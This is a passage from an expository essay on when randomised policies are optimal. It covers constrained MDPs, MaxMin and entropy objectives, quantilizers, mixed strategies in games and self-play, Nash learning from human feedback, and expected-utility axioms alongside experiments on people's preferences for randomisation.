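For a single choice between A and B, the polytope of occupancy measures is a line segment from "always A" to "always B". The limit cuts off the end at A and makes a new end at p = 0.3. In larger problems, the limit makes a flat cut through the polytope, which removes some corners and creates new ones where the cut crosses an edge. A new corner can be the only optimum, and its policy randomises.

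The proof from advantages fails here because it relies on switching to a better policy. At p = 0.3, A has an advantage of 0.7, so always choosing A would earn more, but that policy would violate the limit.

The best mixture may depend on where the agent starts. In a one-step simplification of an example by Szepesvári, an agent that starts on the right receives 1 under both a main reward and a second reward. An agent that starts on the left can stay and receive nothing, or move right and receive 1 under the main reward and −1 under the second. The second reward must average at least 0. If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, it should move right from there with probability 1/4. If it starts there 90% of the time, the best probability is 1/9, and if it always does, the best probability is 0. So, unlike in an ordinary MDP, no policy is best from every start distribution.

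### How much randomness a constraint needs

With n constraints, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most n states. Szepesvári credits this bound to Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs. The bound follows from a counting argument. Occupancy measures satisfy one flow condition for each state, and the n constraints add n more. A corner of the resulting region has at most as many non-zero entries as conditions, which is the number of states plus n. Every state the agent reaches needs at least one non-zero entry, so at most n remain for extra actions.

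Before the book appeared, Ross (1989) proved a version of the bound for long-run average reward in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proved one for discounted problems with countably many states. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses Altman's results to bound the randomness in trials that change how they allocate treatments as data come in.

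If the agent makes the choice repeatedly and can use memory, it may not need to randomise. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between A and B, and A may take up at most 30% of its discounted time. With a discount factor of one half, the fixed sequence that starts B, A and then repeats B, B, A, A forever gives A exactly 30%. Skalse and Abate show in one of their proofs that such a sequence exists for any share when the discount factor is at least one half. For long-run averages with one constraint, Ross proves that a policy that rotates between actions without randomising is also optimal. The 30% mixture is therefore the unique optimum for a single choice, but for repeated choices it is unique only among stationary policies.

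Ruling out randomness, perhaps to make decisions easier to explain, can make a constrained problem much harder. Checking whether some stationary policy meets the limits is a linear programming problem, but Szepesvári shows that checking whether some deterministic policy does is NP-hard. The proof starts with a map of N towns joined by one-way roads. The agent receives 1 whenever it leaves its home town, and two limits force its expected return to equal 1/(1 − γ^N), the return from leaving home every N steps. A deterministic policy achieves this only by visiting every town once before coming home, and finding such a tour is a well-known hard problem.

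### Turning the constraint into a price

A designer might replace the limit with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. Action A then gives a reward of 1 − λ and action B gives 0. If λ is below 1, the agent should always choose A, and if λ is above 1, it should always choose B. At λ = 1 the actions tie, so every policy is optimal, including choosing A 30% of the time.

The same happens in any constrained MDP. With the right Lagrange multipliers, the constrained optimum also maximises the reward minus the constrained quantities, each weighted by its multiplier. This adjusted reward is an ordinary Markovian reward, so if the constrained optimum randomises, some deterministic policies tie with it. In the example, one of the tied policies breaks the limit and another earns nothing. Szepesvári calls it a fallacy to think that finding the right multipliers solves the problem. The multipliers measure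 how much the limits reduce the agent's reward, but the designer still needs the limits to choose among the tied policies.

Constrained MDPs are therefore consistent with the impossibility result. They make a stochastic policy the unique optimum by changing which policies are allowed, and no single reward function on the same states and actions can make such a policy the unique optimum. With an entropy bonus of weight b, however, a fixed penalty is enough, and setting it to 1 + 0.847b makes choosing A 30% of the time the unique optimum.

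Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limited for problems with constraints. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* instead aims to specify exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. It builds on the standard axioms of expected utility, under which a lottery between two options is never better than both. A designer who wants action A 30% of the time and action B otherwise prefers the lottery to either action alone, so this goal falls outside the hypothesis.

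### Training with a moving price

Designers often don't know the right penalty per unit of cost, so they adjust it during training. They raise it when the agent's cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below.

Suppose the price starts at 0 and after each round changes by 0.1 times the gap between the expected cost and 0.3. Suppose also that the agent learns the best policy for the current price in every round. While the price is below 1, the agent always chooses A and the price rises by 0.07 per round. Once the price passes 1, the agent always chooses B and the price falls by 0.03 per round. The agent keeps switching, and in the long run it chooses A in 30% of rounds.

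The average cost must converge to the limit because the price stays between 0 and 1.07. The total change in price is 0.1 times the sum of the gaps between the cost and the limit, so after T rounds the average cost is within 10.7/T of the limit. After 1,000 rounds, the difference is at most about 0.011.

The policy itself never converges, and stopping training after any round leaves an agent that always chooses A or always chooses B. To use the average, the designer can draw one of the past policies at random and have the agent follow it for a whole run. Averaging the policies' action probabilities also works in this example, but like other per-state mixtures, it can give a different return from the random draw when there are several states.

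Szepesvári recommends updating the Lagrange multiplier much faster than the policy. The multiplier then rises soon after the agent drifts above the limit and falls soon after it drifts below, which pushes the agent back towards the right mixture. In a simulation with one state, two actions and a target of one half, the policy converged when the multiplier moved faster. When the policy moved faster, the multiplier converged but the policy kept swinging between its extremes. Szepesvári says that most papers on the subject used the faster policy, and that this cannot work. That is true of the final policy but not necessarily of the average, and Szepesvári lists averaging as a remedy. Another listed remedy is a small extra penalty for breaking the limit, which reduces the swings by making the objective curved.

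The recommended method isn't proven either. Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of it, and it converged slowly, with worrying oscillations, even in the simple simulation.

### Objectives that favour balance

Adding a constraint can make an objective nonlinear in the occupancy measure. So can combining several expected returns with a concave function, whose value at an average of two points is at least the average of its values at those points.

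Suppose action A gives 1 unit of one reward, action B gives 1 unit of another, and the designer wants to maximize the smaller of the two expected returns. If the agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, the objective is min(p, 1 − p), which is highest only at p = 1/2. Skalse and Abate call this objective MaxMin. Similarly, if each move in rock, paper, scissors gives 1 unit of its own reward, the smallest of the three expected returns is highest only when the agent plays each move with probability 1/3.

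Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can rank policies in the same order as a function of several expected returns only if a weighted sum of those returns also gives that order. For MaxMin in the two-action example, equal weights produce a tie and any other weights favour one action.

MaxMin is also awkward for gradient methods because min(p, 1 − p) has a sharp point at its peak. Skalse and Abate suggest a smooth version that averages the expected returns but gives more weight to the lower ones. In this example it equals

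1/2 − (p − 1/2) · tanh(α(p − 1/2)),

where α controls how much extra weight the lower return gets. The fair coin is the unique optimum for every positive α.

Not every nonlinear objective favours mixing. If the objective is the larger of the two expected returns, max(p, 1 − p), a fair coin is the worst choice. Ranking policies by one reward and using a second only to break ties doesn't require mixing either. The policies that are best by the first reward form a face of the polytope, and the second reward reaches its maximum over that face at one of its corners.

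Some designers list the reasonable trade-offs before choosing one. A policy is efficient if no other policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds all the efficient deterministic policies by searching the corners of a polytope. In the two-action example, the list would include "always A" and "always B" but not the fair coin, which is also efficient and is the only policy that is optimal under MaxMin.

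A concave objective can also apply to a single reward. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies a controller that maximises the average of a fixed top fraction of its rewards over the long run. Suppose that fraction is one half, action A pays 10 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, and action B always pays 4. Always choosing A scores 5, and always choosing B scores 4. Choosing A two thirds of the time scores 6, because the top half of the rewards then consists only of tens and fours. The paper proves that some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most one state.

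### Visiting states evenly

A designer who wants an agent to explore may ask it to maximise the entropy of the states it visits. Suppose an agent in a hall can enter the left room or the right room, and always returns to the hall afterwards. If it goes left with probability p, it spends half its time in the hall, p/2 in the left room and (1 − p)/2 in the right room. The entropy of these shares is

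log 2 + ½ · [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)],

which is highest only at p = 1/2. This differs from the entropy bonus in the previous section, which rewards random actions. If four rooms form a ring, an agent that always walks clockwise spends a quarter of its time in each. It has the highest possible state entropy without making any random choices.

Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that a fixed Markovian reward can't, in general, express objectives of this kind. They treat exploration, constraints and imitation of an expert as examples of one class of problem, which they solve with a reward that changes during training. When the objective is state entropy, the reward is higher for states that the agent has rarely visited.

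*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach and keeps a mixture of all the trained policies. In the hall example, if the first policy always goes left, the room on the right becomes more valuable, so the next policy always goes right, and so on. Each policy is deterministic, but the mixture approaches an even split. The changing reward has the same effect as the moving price.

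### Averages of outcomes and outcomes of averages

Whether mixing can help depends on when the designer takes the average. Suppose an agent has one ticket to give to either of two people. If the designer maximises the smaller of their expected numbers of tickets, the agent should toss a fair coin, which gives each person half a ticket on average. If the designer instead takes the smaller number of tickets in each run and then averages over runs, the result is zero whatever the agent does, because one person always gets nothing, even when a coin toss gives both an equal chance.

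With two tickets, the agent can give one to each person. The smaller of their two totals is then 1 in every run, whereas it averages 1/2 if the agent tosses a coin for each ticket. But both methods give each person one ticket on average, so the smaller expected total is 1 either way, and the methods tie under MaxMin.

An objective that averages a function of the outcome is linear in the distribution over trajectories. An agent that sees its history therefore has a deterministic optimal policy for any such objective, by the same argument as for rewards that depend on the past. MaxMin isn't linear in that distribution, because it takes the minimum after averaging.

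Skalse and Abate blur this distinction when they explain why no single reward can express MaxMin. They suggest that the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected, so the optimal policy may not be stationary. But MaxMin depends only on expected returns, and every policy with memory has the same expected returns as some stationary policy. Their explanation does apply to maximising the average of the smaller total. It also applies to MaxMin if the agent can't randomise, because the agent may then need memory to balance the rewards.

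The distinction also matters for risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. A designer can express this preference by maximising the expected square root of the return, which is about 2.24 for the safe option, 1.66 for the gamble, and in between for any random mixture of the two. Expressing the preference therefore doesn't require randomness. However, Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least one half, no Markovian reward can reproduce a curved function of the return like this one across all possible trajectories, so a Markovian reward can't generally express this kind of aversion to risk.

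Penalising the variance of the return doesn't favour randomness either. Variance is concave in the distribution over trajectories, so the variance of a mixture is at least the average of its parts' variances, and usually more. An agent that sees its history can do at least as well with a deterministic policy.

### Quantilizers

In *Quantilizers*, Taylor (2016) proposed an agent that randomises because its designer doesn't fully trust the measure it maximises. The designer chooses a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, and a fraction q. The agent ranks the actions by estimated value and samples from the best fraction q of the base distribution.

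Suppose the base distribution and the estimated values are as follows:

| Action | Base probability | Estimated value | Probability with q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| B | 40% | 2 | 50% |
| C | 10% | 10 | 50% |

The best fifth of the base distribution contains all of C's 10% and another 10% from B, so the agent chooses B and C half the time each.

This policy also solves a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises estimated value but can't give any action more than 1/q times its probability under the base distribution. With q = 0.2, C's probability can't exceed 50%, and the agent gives the rest to B, the next best action. This optimum is unique because the values all differ. A penalty of 8 on C would lower its value to 2, but B and C would then tie, and the reward would no longer determine the mixture.

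The caps also limit harm missing from the estimates. If the hidden harm of each action is never negative, the quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Suppose C looks valuable only because of an error and actually causes harm of 100. The expected harm is then 10 for the base distribution, 50 for the quantilizer, and 100 for an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate. The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, whose own expected harm can be unacceptable if it includes a rare but catastrophic action.

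A KL penalty also keeps the agent near a base distribution, but it doesn't cap the probability of individual actions in this way. With a penalty weight of 1, the optimal policy in this example would choose C 99.8% of the time.

### When the state supplies the randomness

A constrained agent doesn't need to randomise if the state already contains enough randomness. Suppose that before choosing between A and B, the agent sees a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 that has no other effect. Choosing A whenever the number is below 0.3 is a deterministic policy with an expected cost of exactly 0.3. Ignoring the number and choosing A with probability 0.3 is still optimal, but it is no longer the only optimum.

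*Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* proves a general version of this result. An MDP is atomless if no single state has a positive probability of being the start state or the next state, for example when the state includes a continuously varying temperature. In a discounted atomless MDP with any finite number of bounded rewards, every policy has the same expected returns as some deterministic stationary policy. So if a constrained problem of this kind has an optimal policy, it also has a deterministic optimal policy. The same is true when the objective is MaxMin or any other function of finitely many expected returns.

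The general result is harder to prove than the example suggests, because the state usually also affects rewards and transitions. Choosing A only at low temperatures might result in A being chosen the right share of the time but change the agent's other returns. The proof has to show that some division of the states gets all the expected returns right at once.

A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so these policies can produce only finitely many combinations of expected returns. One of them may still meet a particular target if the state includes enough randomness. For example, an agent that sees a random digit from 0 to 9 can meet the 30% limit exactly by choosing A on 0, 1 and 2.

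## Randomising in games and in decision theory

The objectives considered so far stay fixed whatever the agent does. In a game, the agent's reward also depends on an opponent, who may react to the agent's policy.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the opponent's payoffs are the reverse. If the matcher shows heads with probability p and the opponent does so with probability q, the matcher's expected payoff is

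(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If the opponent always plays q = 1/2, every p earns 0. Against any other fixed opponent, a pure choice is best. With q = 0.6, for example, always showing heads earns 0.2, while flipping a fair coin earns 0. A fixed opponent is part of the environment, so this is the two-action example again, with r_A = 2q − 1 and r_B = 1 − 2q.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only equilibrium in matching pennies is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Either choice then earns 0 on average, so neither player does better by mixing than by always choosing the same side. The same is true of every mixed equilibrium. While the others' strategies stay fixed, a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so the actions they mix must all have the same expected payoff.

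Oddly, changing a player's payoffs may therefore leave that player's mixture unchanged and alter the opponent's. Suppose the matcher wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, while the opponent's payoffs stay the same. In the new equilibrium, the matcher still shows heads half the time, because only this keeps the opponent indifferent. The opponent now shows heads a third of the time, which makes heads and tails equally good for the matcher.

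### An opponent who responds

Now suppose the opponent learns p before choosing. If p is above one half, the opponent shows tails and the matcher earns 1 − 2p on average. If p is below one half, the opponent shows heads and the matcher earns 2p − 1. The payoff the matcher can guarantee is therefore

min(2p − 1, 1 − 2p),

which is 0 at p = 1/2 and negative everywhere else. Each of the opponent's replies gives a straight line, but the lower of the two lines has a single peak, as with MaxMin. Game theorists call the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff a maximin strategy.

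The same reasoning makes an even mixture the only maximin strategy in rock, paper, scissors. If a win pays 1 and a loss costs 1, the player's expected payoff is

- P(paper) − P(scissors) against rock,
- P(scissors) − P(rock) against paper,
- P(rock) − P(paper) against scissors.

These three numbers add up to zero, so the smallest is at most zero, and it equals zero only if the three probabilities are equal.

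This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the average reward for each action is no longer fixed but depends on the opponent's reply, which depends on the policy. Montúfar and colleagues point out that games share two features with the partially observable problems in which randomising helps: the reward depends on something the agent can't see, and the agent's behaviour influences that thing. In matching pennies, a pure choice would be optimal if the opponent never reacted, and the matcher would lose every round, whatever the value of p, if the opponent reacted after seeing the matcher's coin.

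### Why players mix

If players in equilibrium have no strict reason to mix, it is unclear why they would choose exactly the right probabilities. John Harsanyi's 1973 answer, now known as purification, is that players may have small reasons, hidden from their opponents, for favouring one action.

Suppose the matcher gets an extra payoff of 0.01x for showing heads, and the opponent gets an extra 0.01y. x and y are drawn independently from between −1 and 1, and each player sees only their own number. In equilibrium, each player shows heads exactly when their own number is positive. To each player, the other then appears to be tossing a fair coin, so only the extra payoff makes one side better than the other. Neither player randomises, and each strictly prefers the side they show. Harsanyi proved that the mixed equilibria of almost all finite games arise in this way as the private extra payoffs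 shrink towards zero.

Purification, like the random reward shocks described earlier, explains how deterministic choices can produce a mixture, but it needs variation that the opponent can't see.

Mixing can be strictly better when a player has to commit to a policy in public. Suppose a guard can protect one of two sites each night. A thief who attacks an unguarded site takes 3 from the first site or 1 from the second, and gets nothing from a guarded one. The thief knows how often the guard visits each site but not where the guard will be tonight. If the guard protects the first site with probability p, the expected loss is

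max(3(1 − p), p),

which is lowest only at p = 3/4, where it equals 0.75. Always guarding the first site loses 1 a night, and always guarding the second loses 3. A fixed rota that covers the first site on three nights out of four has the right proportions, but a thief who learns the rota can take 3 on every fourth night.

Commitment can also help when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. Suppose a bus company charges a fare of 2, each inspection costs it 1, and passengers caught without a ticket pay a fine of 10 to the state. Once passengers have decided whether to buy a ticket, an inspection only costs the company money, so without a commitment it would never inspect and nobody would pay. If it commits to inspecting 20% of passengers, the expected fine equals the fare. Assuming that passengers pay when they are indifferent, the company earns 1.8 per passenger, compared with 1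 if it inspects everyone. The unique optimum is 20%, because a higher rate adds inspection costs without bringing in more fares, and a lower rate brings in no fares.

When the time came for each inspection, the company would still gain by skipping it. It has a reason to randomise when choosing a policy that passengers can observe, so the policy works only if passengers believe the company will keep to it.

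### Training against a moving opponent

If a designer freezes the opponent's policy during training, the learner faces an ordinary MDP. Against an opponent who shows heads 60% of the time, reward training pushes the matcher towards always showing heads. This is the best reply to that opponent, but a new opponent can beat it every time by showing tails.

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself or against other agents that are also learning. Suppose the two players in matching pennies take turns learning the best reply to each other. The matcher learns heads, the opponent switches to tails, the matcher switches to tails too, the opponent returns to heads, and the cycle repeats. Each player shows heads half the time over a full cycle, although neither ever has a mixed policy. The moving price in the previous section produced the same pattern, with the price acting as the opponent.

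Smaller updates don't remove the cycle by themselves. Let a = p − 1/2 and b = q − 1/2 be the players' distances from equilibrium, so that the matcher's expected payoff is 4ab. If both players take gradient steps of size α at the same time, a changes by 4αb and b changes by −4αa. The squared distance from equilibrium, a² + b², grows by a factor of 1 + 16α² at every step, so the policies spiral outwards.

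A penalty for extreme policies can reverse this. If each player loses λ/2 times the square of their own distance from an even split, the multiplier becomes

(1 − αλ)² + 16α².

This is below 1, and the policies spiral inwards, only if α is less than 2λ/(16 + λ²). Steps must be smaller than about 0.118 when λ = 1 and about 0.0125 when λ = 0.1, so a weaker penalty requires smaller steps. In this game the penalty doesn't move the equilibrium, but in most games it does, so a designer needs to weaken it as training proceeds.

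Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, used this approach to build Ataraxos, a program that plays the board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and an opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos with strong regularisation and large updates at first, then reduced both together. They explain that matching the two damps the cycles that hidden information otherwise causes.

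A second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. During a game, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this network, plays out candidate moves under each one, and updates its policy once more for the current decision. It draws its own starting arrangement at random from a trained distribution.

Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos over 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The series lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses between games. In demonstration games at the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 and lost 2. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) reports that training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash, a Stratego program Google DeepMind presented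 in 2022, would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at current prices.

The long series is a better test of mixing than a single game, because an expert has time to learn a predictable opponent's habits. Sokota and colleagues also say that strong play in Stratego requires a lot of randomisation. But the results don't separate the benefit of randomness from the benefits of better search and better guesses, and one expert's failure to find a weakness doesn't prove that the policy is close to equilibrium.

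The same techniques also set records in Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Mixing isn't necessary there, because the team can replace each player's mixture in turn with a deterministic plan that does at least as well.

Averaging is another way to deal with cycles. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent by plain policy-gradient self-play on a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. A moving average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest version. This is weak evidence that averages are closer to equilibrium, because averaging parameters differs from averaging policies and also smooths out ordinary training noise.

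### Preferences that form a cycle

Researchers can also treat language-model training as a game. Suppose three people rank three answers as follows:

- the first person prefers A to B and B to C,
- the second prefers B to C and C to A,
- the third prefers C to A and A to B.

Each person's ranking is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. A reward model has to give each answer a single number, so it can't represent this cycle.

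Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with one that compares two answers at a time. They look for the policy π that maximises

min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from π to one from a rival policy π′. In the example above, this is rock, paper, scissors. Always giving A loses to C two thirds of the time. Giving each answer a third of the time wins half of the comparisons against every rival, and no other policy can guarantee as much.

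Munos and colleagues give an example in which the groups differ slightly in size. Each group has one strong preference, and the three preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of people, the equilibrium policy gives the three answers with probabilities 35%, 35% and 30%. A policy that maximises the score from a standard reward model gives one answer every time. If the first group is instead slightly larger than the others, the reward-maximising policy switches to a different answer, while the equilibrium probabilities change only slightly.

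Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of human preferences. This is true when preferences form a cycle, but not when people simply disagree. If A and B are the only answers and 51% of people prefer A, the equilibrium is to give A every time, because A wins a majority against any mixture that includes B. So the method doesn't prevent the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues describe. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage more precisely, noting that the equilibrium remains well defined when preferences are cyclic.

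How much this matters depends on how often people's preferences form cycles. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) argues against assuming that they don't, and Munos and colleagues describe the question as a long-standing subject of research. The three-person example shows that a group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent.

In practice, the game usually includes a KL penalty on both policies. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty makes the objective strictly concave in one player's policy and strictly convex in the other's, so the equilibrium is unique. Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm for finding it, Nash-MD, in which the model competes against a blend of its current and original policies. They prove that the latest policy converges to this equilibrium when the policy is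 a table of probabilities, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks. Many other methods guarantee convergence only for the mixture of all past policies, which would require a designer to store many copies of a large model.

### Why a coin toss never beats the better option

Without an opponent, the standard theory of rational choice leaves no room for a strict preference for randomising. The theory begins with four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes:

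- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

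*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* illustrates independence with two identically weighted coins that both give chocolate on tails. On heads, one gives an apple and the other gives a banana. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer the coin that gives an apple, however the coins are weighted.

Independence rules out a strict preference for mixing. If A is at least as good as B, then A is also at least as good as pA + (1 − p)B, the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

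1. Combine both options with B. Independence implies that pA + (1 − p)B is at least as good as B.
2. Combine both options with A instead. Independence implies that A is at least as good as pA + (1 − p)B.

The lottery therefore lies between A and B. If A and B are equally good, the lottery is exactly as good as either.

Adding the other axioms gives the full result that a lottery's utility is the average of its parts' utilities. Suppose there is a best outcome and a worst one. By continuity, any outcome X is as good as some lottery between these two. Let u(X) be the probability of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, we can replace A and B in pA + (1 − p)B with their equivalent lotteries without making the whole better or worse. What remains is a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability

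p · u(A) + (1 − p) · u(B),

and this is its utility. If u(A) is 0.8 and u(B) is 0.4, a fair coin toss between them has a utility of 0.6. This is the same straight line as in the two-action example.

### Which goals a reward can express

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* applies these four axioms to preferences over histories, the sequences of observations and actions that an agent experiences. The axioms are enough to guarantee a reward function that depends on the whole history. The reward for a new step is the amount by which that step raises the history's utility.

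A Markovian reward requires the fifth axiom, which limits how a shared first step can affect the preference between two futures. The paper proves that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a utility function of the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where t is a step, h is the rest of the history, and r(t) is the reward. The discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step, so the result covers more than the usual fixed discount factor.

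A goal that ranks a coin toss above both of its outcomes violates independence, so even a reward that depends on the whole history can't express it. The goal with a cost limit of 0.3 in the previous section is an example. Always choosing B is better than always choosing A, because A breaks the limit. But if each option is replaced with a lottery that gives it with probability 0.2 and gives B otherwise, the preference reverses, which independence forbids. The first lottery gives A 20% of the time, which respects the limit and earns 0.2, while the second always gives B, which earns nothing. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a similar example, and another in which a constraint violates continuity.

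Penalising variance also violates independence, although it doesn't favour mixing. An agent that maximises its average return minus twice the variance prefers a guaranteed return of 1 to a guaranteed 0.9. But it ranks an even chance of 1 or nothing, which scores 0, below an even chance of 0.9 or nothing, which scores 0.045. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* attributes the difficulty with one variance-penalised goal to the fifth axiom, and suggests adding the past to the state. With that change, a reward can produce the best policy in the paper's example, but the agent's preferences between lotteries still violate independence.

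The axioms don't prevent an agent from randomising between options when it has no preference between them. An agent can break ties by tossing a coin, and the agents that Thornley and colleagues describe have preferences that violate completeness but not independence. An agent with limited memory may also need to randomise to achieve a goal that satisfies every axiom.

### When a fair coin seems better

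In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to applying the independence axiom to choices that affect several people. Suppose someone has to give an indivisible good to one of two equally deserving people. The two options are equally good, but tossing a fair coin seems better than either because it gives each person a chance.

In Mark Machina's 1989 version, a mother has a single treat for her two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it but strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing either child. The independence axiom implies that she should be indifferent between all three options.

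Machina also considered what happens if the daughter loses the toss and asks for another, pointing out that her mother preferred tossing a coin to giving the treat to her brother. If the mother agreed every time, she would never hand out the treat. She can sensibly refuse because the daughter has already had her chance. Machina took this to show that people who violate independence can behave consistently if they take into account the risks they have already faced.

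Defenders of independence usually reply that these examples describe the outcomes incompletely. "The son gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the son gets the treat because his mother chose him." Suppose an outcome is worth 1.2 after a fair toss and 1 without one. The toss is worth 1.2 on average, so preferring it to choosing either child directly violates no axiom. This also explains why the mother doesn't need to toss again.

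If this defence lets any difference count as part of the outcome, someone could explain away every violation of independence, and the axiom would rule nothing out. One way to avoid this is to allow a new description only when there is a good reason to care about the difference, as there is with fairness. Redescribing outcomes also means that completeness requires preferences about impossible lotteries, such as one in which the son is certain to get the treat after a fair toss.

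A reward function can favour tossing a coin over choosing directly only if the description of the outcome records the toss. Suppose the mother can choose the son, choose the daughter, or toss a coin. A Markovian reward of 1.2 for tossing and 1 for choosing either child makes tossing the unique optimum, but tossing is then itself an action, so her policy is deterministic. If she instead picks at random in her head, and the reward depends only on who gets the treat, the designer can at most make randomising tie with choosing one child outright.

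### Experiments on choosing at random

People often give different answers when someone asks them the same question twice. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether they do this on purpose. They asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries. Some pairs had an obviously better option and others were hard. In one hard question, the students chose between these two lotteries, with each amount equally likely:

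- 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens,
- 16, 16, 94 or 94 tokens.

In one part of the experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked the same questions several times, far apart and without warning. In another, they asked each question three times in a row and told the students in advance that they would. They paid for only one randomly selected round from these two parts, so students couldn't collect a mix of prizes by varying their answers.

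When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% did so when the repetitions came in a row. Nearly all the changes were on the hard questions. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had varied their answers to consecutive repetitions said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify.

Changing an answer doesn't prove a strict preference for randomising, because someone who is indifferent may do the same. Agranov and Ortoleva therefore also offered a simulated coin toss for one token (5 cents). An expected-utility maximiser would never pay for it, yet 29% of the students did at least once. This is stronger evidence, although it applies to a minority. Some of those choices were probably mistakes, since 4% of the students paid for the coin even in questions where one lottery was at least as good as the other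 whatever the die showed.

Agranov and Ortoleva compare three explanations: people's tastes may vary from moment to moment (as in Harsanyi's account), people may make mistakes, or they may want to randomise. They argue that tastes and mistakes shouldn't change between consecutive repetitions of a question, so only a wish to randomise explains why 61% of students varied their answers in both parts without choosing a clearly worse lottery. They acknowledge that this depends on their assumption about timing. If tastes can change within seconds, that could also explain the changed answers, but not the decision to pay for a coin.

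In 2019, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues published a model of deliberate randomisation in which a person is unsure how to value risk. The person has several utility functions. For each one, they work out the sure amount that would be as good as a given lottery, and they value the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. They then choose the mixture of the available options that they value most.

Suppose lottery P pays 60 with probability 3/4 and 10 otherwise, and lottery Q pays 100 with probability 0.4 and 20 otherwise. A person considers two utility functions. Under both, each extra unit of money adds 1 to utility up to a threshold and 1/4 above it. The threshold is 20 in one function and 60 in the other.

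| Option | Sure amount, threshold 20 | Sure amount, threshold 60 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 47.5 | 40 |
| Q | 52 | 40 | 40 |
| Fair coin between P and Q | 46 | 43.75 | 43.75 |

The coin is better than either lottery because P looks bad under one function and Q looks bad under the other. If the person chooses P with probability m, the value is

min(52 − 12m, 40 + 7.5m),

which is highest only at m ≈ 0.62. The person's doubt about which utility function to use has the same effect as an opponent in matching pennies. Under either function alone, a pure choice would be best.

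Later experiments suggest that the behaviour is common. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva kept one option fixed, varied the other, and allowed people to randomise between them. Most people did so in most of the questions, over a very wide range of values. Indifference can't easily explain this, since improving one of two equally good options should break the tie. Their 2022 survey, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, also reports a desire to randomise in choices about timing, choices that affect other people, and games.

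The cause is less certain. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate explanations that researchers couldn't tell apart in earlier studies. Adeney found some people whose preferences favour mixtures, as in the model by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, and some with incomplete preferences. But these two groups accounted for only a small proportion of the mixing, and Adeney attributes most of it to choices that are themselves random. If so, many people who mix may not have a goal that makes mixing strictly better.
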